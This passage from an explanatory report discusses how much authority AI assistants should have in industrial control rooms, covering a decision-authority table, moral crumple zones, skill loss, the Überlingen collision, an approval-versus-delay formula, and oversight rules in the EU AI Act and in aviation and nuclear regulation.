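| Start a standby pump after a confirmed pump failure | 2 minutes | Yes | Well tested | High | AI acts without asking and reports it |
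| Cut throughput by a few per cent | 20 minutes | Yes | Well tested | Moderate | AI acts unless vetoed |
| Shut down a whole unit | 20 minutes | Yes, at great cost | Partly tested | Moderate | Consent, with a trip behind it |
| Reroute power to avoid an overload forecast for tomorrow | Hours | Yes | Partly tested | Low | Consent, or advice only |
| Release material that cannot be recovered | 10 minutes | No | Partly tested | High | Consent, with a fixed rule if nobody answers |
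| Respond to an unfamiliar combination of faults | Minutes | Unclear | Untested | High | Advice on causes only, and a shutdown if time runs short |

The last row is the hardest case because the operator has too little time and nobody knows whether the assistant is right. Giving the decision to either one is risky, so the plant should have a safe state that it can reach without a correct diagnosis. At Milford Haven, the operators could have shut down the cracking unit without finding the stuck valve.

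Shutting down is not enough for a reactor, which keeps producing heat, or for an aircraft, which still has to land. Designers of these systems have to provide more time, as NuScale did with reactors that cool themselves.

The plant should use the table to choose an arrangement for each decision, based on the load it expects the operator to have when that decision comes up. Authority does not have to change as the load changes from minute to minute. For example, a standby pump usually has to start in the middle of an upset, so the plant should choose the arrangement that suits a high load.

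### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects to keeping a person nominally in charge of an automated system. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, except that the crumple zone protects the driver, while the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Two of her main cases are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where early accounts focused on the mistakes of the people at the controls.

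A veto in a crowded queue creates this position. The record would show that the assistant announced the action and that the operator had two minutes to object but did not, so the action would look like a human decision. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar warning that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

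A plant could guard against this by logging how many alarms were waiting when each request arrived, how long the operator had it open and which alarms were hidden. If operators regularly open requests after the deadline, the plant should record the actions as the assistant's and hold whoever approved the arrangement responsible for them.

Elish's argument does not show that operators should have less authority. Removing a veto they hold only in name would make it clearer who is responsible, but it would not improve the assistant's decisions.

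### Losing the skill to disagree

To object to an AI assistant, an operator needs knowledge as well as time. Suppose an operator deals with 100 disturbances a year, and an assistant takes over the 95 easiest. The operator now handles only the five hardest, about one every ten weeks, and gets little practice. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and AI assistants extend it from manual control to diagnosis.

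The arrangements differ in which skills operators practise. If the assistant only advises, operators still carry out the actions but get less practice at working out what to do. If it acts with their consent, they practise neither unless they check its proposals properly. On quiet shifts, an assistant could leave some routine disturbances to the operator, or wait for the operator's own diagnosis before showing its suggestion. Both take time that operators don't have during an alarm flood.

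There is little direct evidence on skill loss among control room operators who use AI. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis on energy companies, identifies it as a risk that management, rather than individual operators, must address, but it draws on only three interviews.

### When human approval makes things worse

The opposite objection is that people can overrule a better decision by an automated system. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller covering two workstations told the crew of one, a Tupolev, to descend. Moments later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the other aircraft's system issued an instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the other crew followed their system, so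 both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the automatic collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre in most aircraft, but they don't have to choose between two instructions in the seconds available. The system deals with one narrow, well-understood hazard and coordinates its instructions between the two aircraft, so it is much more like an automatic trip than a general assistant.

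A short calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Waiting for approval is worthwhile if:

p × c × W > (1 − p) × D

Here p is the chance that the assistant is wrong, c is the share of its errors that the operator would catch, W is the harm from a wrong action, and D is the harm from delaying a right one. The formula assumes that the operator never blocks a right action. The table uses hypothetical values, with W set at 100.

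| Situation | p | c | D | Expected harm that approval prevents | Expected harm from delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift | 5% | 60% | 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 | Wait for approval |
| Flood, assistant as reliable as usual | 5% | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 4.75 | Act at once |
| Flood, assistant less reliable | 30% | 20% | 5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | Wait for approval |

In an alarm flood, delay does more harm and a hurried operator catches fewer errors, which are both reasons to let the assistant act. But if the assistant also makes more errors in a flood, it may be better to let the operator decide. Supporters of faster automation tend to assume that the assistant's error rate stays the same in a flood, while sceptics tend to assume that it rises. A plant can measure that rate in a simulator before it decides.

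### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the most explicit law on this subject. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

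Article 14 does not prescribe consent or a veto for control rooms, or set a minimum time for a person to respond. A two-minute veto during a flood might satisfy the wording about overriding the system, but a regulator could well ask whether the oversight was effective. An operator can't check eight requests at once, even if they understand automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for focusing on the companies that supply AI, an approach it says does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

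These duties do not yet apply to critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

They will also cover fewer systems than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid operator's assistant could qualify, but refineries and chemical plants are not on that list. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that AI in such a plant might still qualify as a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates.

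Even an assistant that only advises the operator could be classed as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so keeping a person in the loop does not exempt it.

Aviation authorities have favoured an active role for people. FAA's *Automation* (2003), an American design standard, asked designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation. In 2024 EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency, published guidance that distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and more advanced automation, but covers only the first two in detail. Europe's development plan for air traffic control has five levels of automation, and *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* notes that planners do not expect to fully reach the fifth, which has no human involvement.

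In joint principles published in 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada suggested sorting uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious its failure would be, and building on existing safety engineering where possible.

North American grid standards define an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so they assume a person gives it. But they also require relays that disconnect customers automatically.
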